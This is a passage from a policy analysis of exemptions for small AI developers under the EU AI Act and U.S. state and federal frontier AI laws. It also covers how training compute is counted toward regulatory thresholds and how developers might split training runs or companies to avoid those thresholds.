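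Helping developers comply does not reduce their duties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have set up a pilot template for documenting models, with fields such as the developer's name, the release date and the supported languages. Any developer can fill in those fields in an afternoon. A template for the safety framework would save much more work, though some developers would probably copy it without thinking about their own models.

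A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Under the AI Act, authorities can't fine a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith. The Omnibus gives small firms priority in any EU-wide sandbox that the Commission's AI Office opens, and gives member states until 2 August 2027 to open their own. A firm that enters a national sandbox on that date will have four months before the first high-risk duties apply.

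### Whether small developers are safer

When harm grows with the number of users, exempting small firms is usually worthwhile, as it was for the small factories in the pollution example. Suppose ten companies have 100 million users each and 200 small ones have 50,000 each. If a duty costs every company $1 million a year, exempting the small ones saves $200 million of the $210 million total and gives up about 1 percent of the benefit, because they serve about 1 percent of all users.

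Catastrophic misuse doesn't follow this pattern, because one user of one model can be enough. Suppose that someone who wants help with a weapon has a 1 percent chance of getting it from a model with good safeguards and a 10 percent chance from a model without them. One small lab, with 1 percent of all users, has no safeguards. If would-be attackers choose models the way everyone else does, their average chance is 1.09 percent, so the small lab hardly matters. If they look for the model with the weakest safeguards, as someone planning mass murder has every reason to do, their chance is 10 percent, and the large labs' safeguards do nothing to stop them.

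There are decent arguments for exempting small developers. Many small labs trail the leaders, and a model that can only do what public models already do adds little danger. The definitions of catastrophic risk reflect this by excluding publicly accessible information. A lab with few users also has fewer people trying to misuse its model. The duties that the state laws lift from small developers are mostly about disclosure. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law expressly requires any specific test, so a small lab's safeguards might be the same with or without the exemption.

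The strongest argument for exempting small labs is that they trail the frontier, but this is true of most small labs, not all. Low revenue suggests that a lab has few users, not that its model is weak. Relief for small developers of frontier models should therefore reduce paperwork but keep the requirements for safeguards and incident reports.

### European relief for small firms and mid-caps

The AI Act's relief for small firms mostly concerns high-risk systems, where harm tends to grow with use. It uses the EU's general definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME): fewer than 250 employees, and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The Omnibus added small mid-caps (SMCs), which have outgrown that definition. A Council of the EU document gives their limits as fewer than 750 employees, and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance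 sheet of at most €129 million.

The recitals justify the extension as a way to smooth a company's passage from SME to larger firm, which is the cliff problem again. But the adopted text extends only some of the relief:

- SMEs and SMCs may both use a simplified form for technical documentation, which the Commission has to produce. The outside bodies that assess high-risk systems must accept it.
- Both may scale their quality management systems to their size, as long as they keep the rigor and level of protection the Act requires.
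- Only SMEs may comply with parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way, and only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Before the Omnibus, only microenterprises could.
- Both get lower maximum fines, but the reduction for SMCs doesn't cover prohibited practices.

For most companies, the maximum fine is a percentage of worldwide turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is higher. The limits are 3 percent and €15 million for an ordinary breach of the high-risk rules, and 7 percent and €35 million for a prohibited practice, such as selling an app designed to make fake nude images of real people without their consent. Where the relief applies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

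| Company | Maximum for an ordinary breach | Maximum for a prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| SME, €40 million turnover | €1.2 million | €2.8 million |
| SMC, €100 million turnover | €3 million | €35 million |
| Larger firm, €200 million turnover | €15 million | €35 million |

When a company outgrows the SME definition, its maximum fine for a prohibited practice rises roughly tenfold. This increase is easy to defend because a company can avoid the fine by not engaging in the practice.

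Lower fines for ordinary breaches are harder to justify because they save nothing for a company that complies. Suppose the SMC in the table would spend €400,000 to comply and faces a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine if it doesn't. The expected fine was €750,000 under the old €15 million maximum but is €150,000 under the new one, so breaking the rule is now cheaper than complying.

The SME definition also, oddly, covers some well-funded start-ups, because a company needs to satisfy only one of the two financial limits. A firm with 100 employees, €1 billion in the bank and €2 million in turnover is an SME, and its maximum fine for an ordinary breach is €60,000. The AI Act sets fines for providers of general-purpose models in a separate article, where the maximum is the higher of 3 percent of turnover and €15 million for firms of every size. Drafters who adapt the European formula for a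 frontier law should use the version in that article.

The AI Act's definition of a small mid-cap may already differ from the one in other EU laws. In June 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed that several other laws, including financial market rules, would use wider limits of fewer than 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). The AI Act refers to the Commission's 2025 recommendation, which has lower limits. A company with 900 employees and €180 million in turnover could therefore count as a small mid-cap under financial market rules but not under the AI Act.

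### Colorado's exemption and its repeal

Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or insure. It exempted small businesses that use such systems, called deployers, from running a risk management program, completing an impact assessment and publishing a statement about the systems in use (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). According to the National Law Review, the exemption covered deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees that didn't train the system on their own data. HR Dive reported that they also had to make an impact assessment available to consumers.

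The training condition was sensible. A small employer that buys a finished hiring tool can rely on the maker's assessment of it, but once the employer retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions, that assessment no longer describes the tool the employer is using.

The exemption didn't satisfy critics. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) would have widened it, but the bill failed and legislators postponed the whole act. They replaced the act in May 2026. Alston & Bird (2026) noted that the new law does not exempt small deployers. It also does not require anyone to run risk management programs or conduct impact assessments.

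The remaining duties are cheap enough for a small business. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer must tell people that it uses the technology, which it can do with a prominent posting or link. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. That person can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to provide a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable," a phrase that should let a ten-person firm offer less than a bank. The attorney general must generally give violators 60 days to fix a problem, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

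Colorado removed the size line by reducing the duties to ones nearly everyone could meet. Someone who applies for a job at a 30-person company now has a right to notice and review that doesn't depend on legislators continuing to cover small firms. But a large insurer no longer has to assess its systems for bias in advance, although it could easily afford to. Removing the small-business line also didn't make coverage universal. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes the law for still exempting many industries likely to use these systems. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

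A similar trade would work badly in frontier laws, because a duty cheap enough for every frontier developer, such as a short transparency report, is far less than the public should expect from the largest.

### Open models

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license is exempt from the first two duties. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so the provider of an open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP normally has all four duties, plus others such as testing and incident reporting.

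This exemption is well designed. Anyone can study a published model, so openness partly serves the purpose of the documentation duties. Safety testing before release matters more for open models, because outsiders can train the safeguards out and the developer can't recall the copies. The definition of open is also fairly strict. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licenses that forbid commercial use, so a company can't claim the exemption while reserving commercial use for itself.

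One European rule fits open models poorly. It requires companies that supply part of someone else's high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can hardly sign an agreement with every company that downloads them. The Omnibus has now added fines for breaking the rule.

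The American frontier laws have no exemption for open models. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report. Open developers get some indirect relief from the revenue tests, because a lab that gives its model away earns little from it and will often stay below $500 million, or even the federal bill's $50 million. This doesn't help an open lab owned by a large company, because the owner's revenue counts too.

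That relief has little to do with how risky the model is. It also works badly alongside incident reporting, because the developer of an open model can't see what users do with it, and reporting the theft of weights that are already public serves no purpose. The duties that apply before release matter most for an open model. A drafter could require any frontier developer that plans to publish weights, whatever its revenue, to test the model and send the results to the regulator some weeks before release.

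### Universities and researchers

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" they engage in academic research, while SB 53 has no such exclusion, as Gluck notes. The FRONTIER Act's definitions don't have one either. The clause currently saves universities little money because few could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 would cost about $70 million. It would matter more if training became much cheaper.

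The academic exclusion does keep a university from being placed in the same tier as the largest labs because of a single model. The state laws use total revenue, and a university with a teaching hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year, so without the exclusion, one academic model above the compute threshold would be enough. The federal bill has less need of an academic exclusion because its large tier requires $1 billion in AI spending.

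RAISE's research exemption is too generous because it removes even the duty to report an incident, although stealing weights from a university gives a thief the same model as stealing them from a company. It is also too narrow because it covers only accredited institutions, so a nonprofit laboratory doing identical research is not exempt.

Colorado's new law instead exempts research as an activity. It doesn't cover a developer that builds and uses a system solely for research, provided the research doesn't use the system to make a consequential decision about anyone. The AI Act similarly excludes models developed solely for scientific research. A frontier law could combine these approaches by excusing any research body from the framework and the audit until it deploys the model or gives the weights to someone else, while still requiring it to report incidents throughout.

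### A minimum for every frontier developer

The revenue floor in the June federal draft would have exempted a start-up with $40 million in revenue from reporting the theft of its frontier model to the government. The FRONTIER Act closed that gap by dropping the floor from the basic tier.

The argument for requiring every developer to report incidents is that the reports cost little and the regulator has no other way to get the information. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short, plain description of what happened. If a start-up spent 100 hours setting up a reporting process, at the $100.61 an hour that Rinehart used for lawyers, it would pay about $10,000, or 0.014 percent of the cost of a $70 million training run. Whistleblower protection costs even less in principle, because it only forbids retaliation.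 It may also matter more at a small lab, which probably has no auditor and little outside scrutiny.

Critics can reply that the hours of work are the smallest part of the burden. A start-up has to decide within 72 hours whether something strange amounts to an incident, probably with an outside lawyer, and under the federal bill a wrong decision could cost up to $1 million a day. Start-ups may report everything to be safe, which could overwhelm the regulator. A ban on retaliation can also turn an ordinary dismissal into a lawsuit that could put a ten-person app company out of business. The June draft's whistleblower section offered double back pay plus damages and attorney's fees, and the summary applied it to "AI companies" without mentioning size.

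This objection is persuasive against extending the minimum to the whole AI industry, but weak for companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A drafter can address most of it without an exemption by letting a start-up send a two-line notice within 72 hours and a full report a month later, and by setting the penalty as a share of the start-up's spending.

The existing laws on safety incidents are weaker than their wording suggests. California and New York count unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the FRONTIER Act counts the access alone. Both states let their attorneys general seek penalties only from large developers, so a small developer that hides an incident risks little.

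Whistleblower protection has gaps too. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. In a lab of twenty people, the engineer who notices a problem may not have that responsibility. Illinois has similar protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but RAISE has none, and the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none. Covering everyone who works for a frontier developer, including contractors, would add almost no cost.

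### How exemptions misfire

A small firm can lose its status by taking an investment. Under the EU definition, a company that owns 25 percent or more of another is normally its partner, and the same percentage of that company's staff and finances counts toward the smaller firm's totals. If a start-up with 60 employees sells 30 percent of its shares to a chip supplier with 20,000, it counts as having 6,060 employees and is neither an SME nor a small mid-cap. If it had raised the same money from a venture capital fund, it would normally have kept its status. The two-year buffer for firms that outgrow the limits doesn't help, because under the Commission's guide to the definition, a change of ownership takes effect at once.

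Counting an investor's size when measuring a small firm stops large companies from avoiding obligations by moving their work into small ones, so drafters shouldn't drop the rule entirely. The rule is reasonable after a full takeover, since the parent can pay for compliance, but a minority investor may pay for none of it. One option is to count only investors with control, and to give the firm 90 days after a purchase to produce documents, with no grace period for incident reports.

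Large firms can also use an exempt partner without owning any of it. A company could fund a university to train a frontier model as academic research, then take an exclusive license to the result. RAISE doesn't cover the university, and the company didn't train the model. The FRONTIER Act has a related gap, because its definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A small lab could therefore give its model to a larger one for further development without publishing a transparency report. Withdrawing the exemption from work done for, or mainly funded by, a company that doesn't qualify would close the university route.

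Careless cross-references can also undo an exemption. The FRONTIER Act exempts small developers from writing a safety framework, yet it requires every frontier developer's transparency report to include the risk assessments made under "the frontier AI framework at issue." A small developer could leave that part blank, but a cautious lawyer might tell it to write a framework anyway. The state laws avoid this problem by requiring only large developers to include summaries of these assessments.

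Contracts most often undo a small firm's relief when the buyer has legal duties of its own. Under the AI Act, a small supplier may fill in the simplified form for its own high-risk system. But if it sells a component to a large manufacturer, their written agreement must give the manufacturer whatever it needs to comply fully, which could mean filling in the long form. Colorado's new law limits one kind of contractual pressure by voiding clauses that make one party cover another's own violations of the state's anti-discrimination law. The EU could go further and let small suppliers satisfy their customers with the same simplified form that assessment bodies already have to accept.

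## Counting split training runs and split companies

A developer can stay below a threshold by splitting a training run or a company. Whether this works depends on which computing operations a law adds together and which companies it treats as one.

### Which operations count

Pre-training is only the first stage that uses computing power. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts many problems, and a score for each attempt, often supplied by a separate reward model, determines how its weights change. Many developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. They may train several branches, which are versions that continue from the same starting point in different ways, and keep only the best. They may also merge models by averaging their weights.

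Developers have no agreed standard for which of these to include, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. SB 53 covers the question in one sentence, while the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it an annex. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Industry has its own version in the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest AI labs. Those labs have an obvious interest in the result of the count.

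| Computing used for | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | No explicit rule |
| Synthetic data that isn't public | Counts, including rejected samples | No rule | No rule |
| Training reward models | Left out | No rule | No explicit rule |
| Abandoned branches | Mostly left out, if staff only learned lessons from them | No rule | Left out |
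| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | No rule | Left out |
| Merged models | Counts the training of every model merged | No rule | Counts them all if the developer then trains the result further |

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then spends 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Each stage is below 10^26, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 adds them, because its total includes reinforcement learning. The European Commission also adds them, because it treats everything the provider does after the start of pre-training as work on one model. A single company therefore can't escape either law by calling the second stage a new project.

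A rule that counted only pre-training would miss a growing share of training compute each year. If later stages made up 20 percent of the total, a model could use 1.25 × 10^26 operations before a 10^26 threshold covered it. If they made up half, it could use 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff at Google DeepMind, puts pre-training at 90 to 99 percent of the total when the EU drafted the AI Act. By 2025, the compute that labs used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon have made up most of the total.

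Even if a rule counts reinforcement learning, it may be unclear which computation that includes. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, reports that the system used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the updates to the weights would include about 0.2 percent of the work. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the games depended on the model's own state at the time and would have been of little use for training anything else. SB 53's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning is probably broad enough to include all of it too, though the law doesn't specify this.

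Synthetic data is the largest gap in SB 53's count. By Epoch AI's estimate, generating such data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training for phi-4, a Microsoft model that relied on it unusually heavily. At that ratio, a developer that pre-trains with 9 × 10^25 operations would use more than 2 × 10^25 on synthetic data, enough to pass 10^26 if the law counted it. The developer could also buy the data from another company, or set one up to make it. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate any non-public synthetic data, whoever made it, including rejected samples. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count.

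The objection to this rule is that developers generate far more text than they use and can't always trace which of it reached the final training mix. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that other models could reuse, partly so that labs that make their own data aren't worse off than labs that buy it. The Commission's approach seems better for a threshold that developers want to avoid, since they could otherwise move much of their work into data generation. A developer that buys data can ask the seller for a figure. The Commission does let developers leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, so a lab could lower its count by publishing its data, but its competitors could then use it too.

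### Branches, recomputation and gaming

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) takes a much broader view of what to count. It proposes seven principles:

1. Count all the costs and compute that a project has used.
2. Leave out whatever went into open resources that already existed.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemized reports.
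6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

It argues that the Forum's rules would create loopholes because they leave out discarded branches and recomputation, count separately trained models individually, and let developers choose how to calculate.

Branched training runs show the problem most clearly. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^25 operations training a base model, trains five branches from it with 2 × 10^25 each, and releases the best one. The Forum would count 6 × 10^25 operations, although the project used 1.4 × 10^26. Choosing the best of five branches improves the result, and a developer that knows the other four won't count can plan its project to take advantage of this.

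The gain from choosing the best branch is hard to measure, though. Five branches that differ only by chance will end up much alike, while five that test different methods are ordinary research. A law that counted all research could push a lab over the threshold because of a crashed run. A July 2025 revision of *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* narrowed the first principle to compute "upstream" of the final system. That should exclude unrelated experiments, but it leaves room to argue about whether a branch the developer tested and dropped counts.

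Recomputation is a harder case for the critics. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as many operations. To save memory, developers often discard the results of the forward pass and calculate them again, which adds up to a third to the total. The repeated work doesn't improve the model, so counting it would mostly penalize developers whose chips have less memory. The main drawback of leaving it out is that developers' reports become harder to check. Chip logs and cloud bills include recomputation, so a developer whose chips performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations could claim that 3 × 10^25 of them were recomputation and report 9 × 10^25. An inspector would need to see how the training code ran to verify the claim.

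The fifth principle could avoid both disputes. A developer could list the compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, discarded branches and recomputation separately, with only the first three counting toward the threshold. A regulator that saw a project with 6 × 10^25 operations in the final model and 8 × 10^25 in discarded branches would know to ask questions, and could change what counts if the pattern became common. Developers already track most of this to manage their chips, so the extra work should be small.

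The European Commission doesn't count compute spent on evaluations and red-teaming, and the third principle leaves out anything that serves only to reduce risk. Both exclusions avoid discouraging testing. But much reinforcement learning makes a model both safer and more useful, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to describe it as safety work. Drafters can avoid disputes over this by excluding only work that doesn't change the model's weights, as the Commission's examples do.

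### The margin of error

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, and a developer near the line may prefer whichever gives the lower answer. The first multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Take 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, running at half of it. They perform 7 × 10^25 operations in about 82 days, and another 4 × 10^25 in about 47. The other method starts from the model's design, using the approximation

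C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 29 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the two results agree.

The two methods often don't agree this well. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a run that comes to 8 × 10^25 by one method could come to 1.12 × 10^26 by the other. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and would apply the threshold to the geometric mean, which here is about 9.5 × 10^25. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the compute. A developer that took full advantage of this could report just under 10^26 for a model that used almost 1.25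 × 10^26.

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. The Frontier Model Forum tolerates approximations of less than 5 percent, but this limit applies only to simplifications within a calculation.

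It makes more sense to apply the threshold to the higher of the two estimates. Most developers will be far from the threshold, so the choice won't affect them. Those it does affect would only have to produce a transparency report and report incidents, unless they also pass a revenue or spending test. Developers should be allowed to adjust for recomputation only if they keep the logs to support it.

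### Whose operations they are

SB 53 adds up revenue across affiliates but doesn't clearly do the same for compute. Its definition of a frontier developer covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and it doesn't mention affiliates. The revenue test applies only to developers that meet this definition, so if no affiliate meets it, their combined revenue doesn't matter.

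Suppose that company A pre-trains the model in the earlier example with 7 × 10^25 operations, and company B, which has the same owner, does the reinforcement learning with 4 × 10^25. Training took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company reached the threshold alone. On a literal reading, nobody is the model's frontier developer, and no one has to publish a transparency report or report an incident, even if the common owner earns $50 billion a year.

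California's attorney general would have two decent replies. First, if B did the work on A's behalf, then A arguably "used" B's computing power, just as a developer uses the chips it rents from a cloud company. Second, the law counts the original training run in the total of a developer that modifies an existing model, so B's total might be 1.1 × 10^26 operations after all. A judge might hesitate to accept the second reply, because it would also make any start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model a frontier developer. Neither reply works well against two unrelated companies that train a model together from the start and use 5.5 × 10^25 operations each.

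California's vetoed SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so the two partners could have counted as one. SB 53's definitions do not include "person".

The federal bill is slightly better on this point. The U.S. House text defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using enough computing power, regardless of how much of that power the entity itself used, so both partners could qualify. But the bill omits California's wording on intention, so a lab that has begun a run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations could argue that it has no frontier model, and therefore no duties, until the count passes 10^26.

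European law mostly avoids the problem because it counts compute per model and places duties on whoever puts the model on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that commissions a model from another company and releases it under its own name is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides this case by case, which gives partners less certainty but makes it hard for all of them to avoid the duties.

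### What makes two companies affiliates

California's definition of an affiliate covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries." The federal bill's definition is narrower because the U.S. House of Representatives text dated 22 July 2026 doesn't mention direct control. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary," is controlled by another through one, or shares a controlling owner with another through one.

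The missing "directly" could matter a great deal. Suppose a retail group with $200 billion in revenue directly owns an AI lab that has spent $2 billion on AI in three years and sold nothing. Read literally, the definition doesn't make the group an affiliate, so the group's revenue doesn't count, and the lab fails the $50 million revenue test and stays in the light tier. If the group owned the lab through a holding company, the lab would count as large. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this, and a court might well read direct control into the definition. The bill has other drafting errors, such as references to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions are numbered, not lettered. Adding "directly or" to the definition would remove the doubt.

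Neither text defines control. American merger law treats a company as controlled by anyone who holds at least half of its voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors. A clear test like this suits a size threshold because a developer must know its status without litigation. A fallback should cover an owner who holds less than half but makes the decisions in practice.

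Large technology companies own substantial minority stakes in several AI labs. Under a 50 percent ownership test, an investor with a 30 percent stake isn't an affiliate, so its revenue isn't added to the lab's. This is usually right, because a 30 percent owner can't order the lab to comply. It is wrong when the investor also provides most of the lab's chips and can veto its training plans. The fallback test should cover that case, and drafters can list those two facts as signs of control.

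**Joint ventures.** If two companies each own half of a joint venture and neither alone controls it, a law that requires control by one owner counts neither company's revenue. Merger law's "at least half" test solves this because both owners meet it. A venture split equally among three companies would still escape, even if each had $10 billion in revenue and the venture could afford a safety framework. A drafter should therefore also combine the revenue of owners who have agreed to act together.

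SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, but it doesn't specify whether affiliates are the companies that were related then or the ones related now. A conglomerate that spins off its lab on 30 December could argue that only the lab's own revenue counts. The federal bill's 36-month window raises the same issue for spending, because the parent may have done all of it. The new company would then have a trained model and $3 billion of research behind it, but no spending of its own on record. A successor rule fixes this by passing on the business's history along with its assets. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had such a rule for models, under which whoever acquired the full rights to a frontier model became its large developer.

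**License-and-hire deals.** In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models without buying the company. Britain's competition authority ruled that the deal was a merger but cleared it. Under a size-based law, this kind of deal leaves the old company as the frontier developer, with little revenue and few employees, and the buyer has no duties if it has never trained a model past 10^26 operations. The gap is narrow today because the companies that make these deals mostly train their own frontier models. A drafter could close the gap by treating an exclusive license to a frontier model as a transfer of the model. American merger rules already treat some exclusive drug-patent licenses as acquisitions.

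Counting affiliates puts a lab with no sales in California's heavier tier if its parent is large enough. It doesn't help when an outside investor gives the lab free computing time instead of cash. Such a lab may have "paid or incurred" little, in the federal bill's words, while using $1 billion worth of chips. Counting donated computing at its market price would solve that.

Adding up affiliated companies' revenue also creates a small double-counting problem. If a lab earns $300 million, all of it from a sister company that resells the service for $350 million, simple addition gives $650 million, although customers paid only $350 million. SB 53 doesn't say whether to remove sales between affiliates. Using consolidated accounts, which leave them out, would give the sensible figure of $350 million.

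### Whether developers have split anything

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has split a training run or a company to avoid a size threshold. The concern rests on the wording of the laws and on how firms have behaved under other laws. American corporations once paid a lower tax rate on their first $25,000 of income, and some businesses divided themselves into many companies to claim the lower rate repeatedly. In 1969, Congress ended the practice for companies under common control.

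The lack of cases is partly to be expected. The laws are new, and the duties probably cost a few million dollars a year at most. Splitting a lab requires separate contracts, staff and accounts, and creates a lasting risk that a court will put it back together, so for most developers it would not be worthwhile. The labs with the most to hide are also too large for any plausible split to bring them below the threshold. The incentive to split would grow if legislators attached expensive duties to the same definitions.

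But nobody is well placed to notice such a split. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to verify them. A developer that used one company for pre-training and another for reinforcement learning might never appear in any regulator's records.

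Heim and Koessler argue that using less compute to escape a rule has a drawback for the developer, because the resulting model tends to be less capable. This argument works well for a developer that stops its run early, but not for one that divides the same run between two companies, because all the operations still go into one set of weights and the model is just as capable. It applies partly to a developer that sells a system made of several separately trained models. Three models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each, with software that sends every question to the most suitable one, use 2.7 × 10^26 in total, but each answer still comes from a model trained with 9 × 10^25. Merging the weights of separate models falls between these last two cases. Erben and colleagues note that a merged model's abilities don't grow in proportion to the compute behind it, and suggest counting any shared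 base only once.

Drafters should worry most about several companies training one model in turn, and much less about a system made of many models. No one is known to have done either, so the remedies should burden honest developers very little.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is an aggregation rule. It could define a person's computing power to include any used to train the same model by its affiliates, anyone acting on its behalf, or anyone with whom it has agreed to develop the model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* does something similar by including formal partners in its definition of a developer. Under the aggregation rule, companies A and B in the earlier example would each be counted as using 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

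The drawback is that several companies may owe the same duty. Partners could name one of themselves to file the reports, with the others liable only if it fails to. A university that contributed 1 percent of the compute to a joint project shouldn't count as a frontier developer, so the rule also needs a minimum share, perhaps 10 percent. Eleven equal partners would each fall below that share and escape the duty, but it seems unlikely that eleven companies would form a consortium to avoid a transparency report.

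**An anti-avoidance clause** covers arrangements the drafter didn't foresee. American merger-notification rules have a suitable one, under which officials disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid notification and apply the law to the substance of the deal. Federal tax law has a stricter version. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer didn't disclose the arrangement.

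Merger law's purpose test is a better model for AI laws than tax law's requirement of a real economic effect. A purpose test would catch a lab that moves its reinforcement learning team into a new subsidiary a month before a training run, with the same managers and chips, but not a lab that has hired the same outside specialist for years. A genuine joint venture would pass the tax test because it changes both partners' economic positions a great deal, yet it may still leave a dangerous model with no responsible developer.

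Any such clause creates uncertainty, because purpose is hard to prove and careful lawyers may advise against harmless partnerships. Regulators can reduce this uncertainty by answering questions before a deal, as the Federal Trade Commission's staff do informally for mergers. Tax law's higher penalty for hidden arrangements is also worth copying, since it gives a developer with a doubtful structure a reason to disclose it. The clause should supplement the aggregation rule rather than replace it, because developers can tell in advance how an aggregation rule applies to them.

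**Advance registration** helps a regulator see the parts of a split training run before someone combines them. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before pre-training, so the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start before training does. A provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring its compute use. The notice is short and consists mainly of the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of the method. Erben and colleagues would ask for it earlier, three to four weeks before training begins, when the developer decides how many chips to use.

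To catch split runs, the registration threshold has to be well below the threshold for duties. If developers had to register any run above 3 × 10^25 operations, both stages of the example would appear in the records, and a regulator could connect them by asking what the model was for. Five companies could keep a run of 5 × 10^26 operations from exceeding a threshold of 10^26 by sharing it equally, but it would take seventeen to stay under a registration threshold of 3 × 10^25. Developers who sell in Europe already have to notify the Commission at 10^25, so registration would add little paperwork for them. The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality, because a training plan tells competitors a lot, and a state agency that holds many of them becomes a target for theft.

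**Records and audits** make the other fixes enforceable. Erben and colleagues propose that providers keep records of the cluster size used in each phase, the share of peak speed achieved, the training time, the model's design and the assumptions behind the estimate. Most of this information already exists, so providers would mainly have to keep it and let auditors see it. Regulators can then compare the two estimation methods and look closely at any model that performs much better than its reported compute would predict. Such performance is only weak evidence of unreported compute, since a better training method has the same effect. Drafters should also require records for runs that end below the threshold, because a company could split one large run into several that each stay under it.

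**Reports from cloud providers** would give regulators information that doesn't come from the developer. Ansari rates billing and usage records as usable now, since providers already collect them to charge customers. A provider could notify the regulator when a customer and its affiliates pass a set number of chip-hours within a year. An H100 at the peak speed used above needs about 8.4 million chip-hours to perform 3 × 10^25 operations, so a reporting line around 8 million would match the registration line. The reporting line should be about half that if the chips run in their faster 8-bit mode, because the Commission's rules count 8-bit operations the same way.

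Cloud reporting has the largest gaps of these repairs and imposes the heaviest burden. Each provider records only the computing it supplies, so no record shows the total for a customer that divides its work among several clouds or does one stage on its own chips. The biggest labs increasingly own their data centers. According to Ansari, software that recognizes AI training from power and network use has reached 95 percent accuracy, but only with customers who weren't trying to fool it. Providers would have to identify who ultimately owns each customer and hand over commercial information about clients, and Erben and colleagues doubt that the EU AI Act gives regulators the authority to ask for it. Because there is no known case of splitting, a legislature could reasonably adopt the aggregation rule, the anti-avoidance clause and registration now, and let the regulator require cloud reports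 only if it finds evidence that developers are hiding runs.

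## Covering models built from other models

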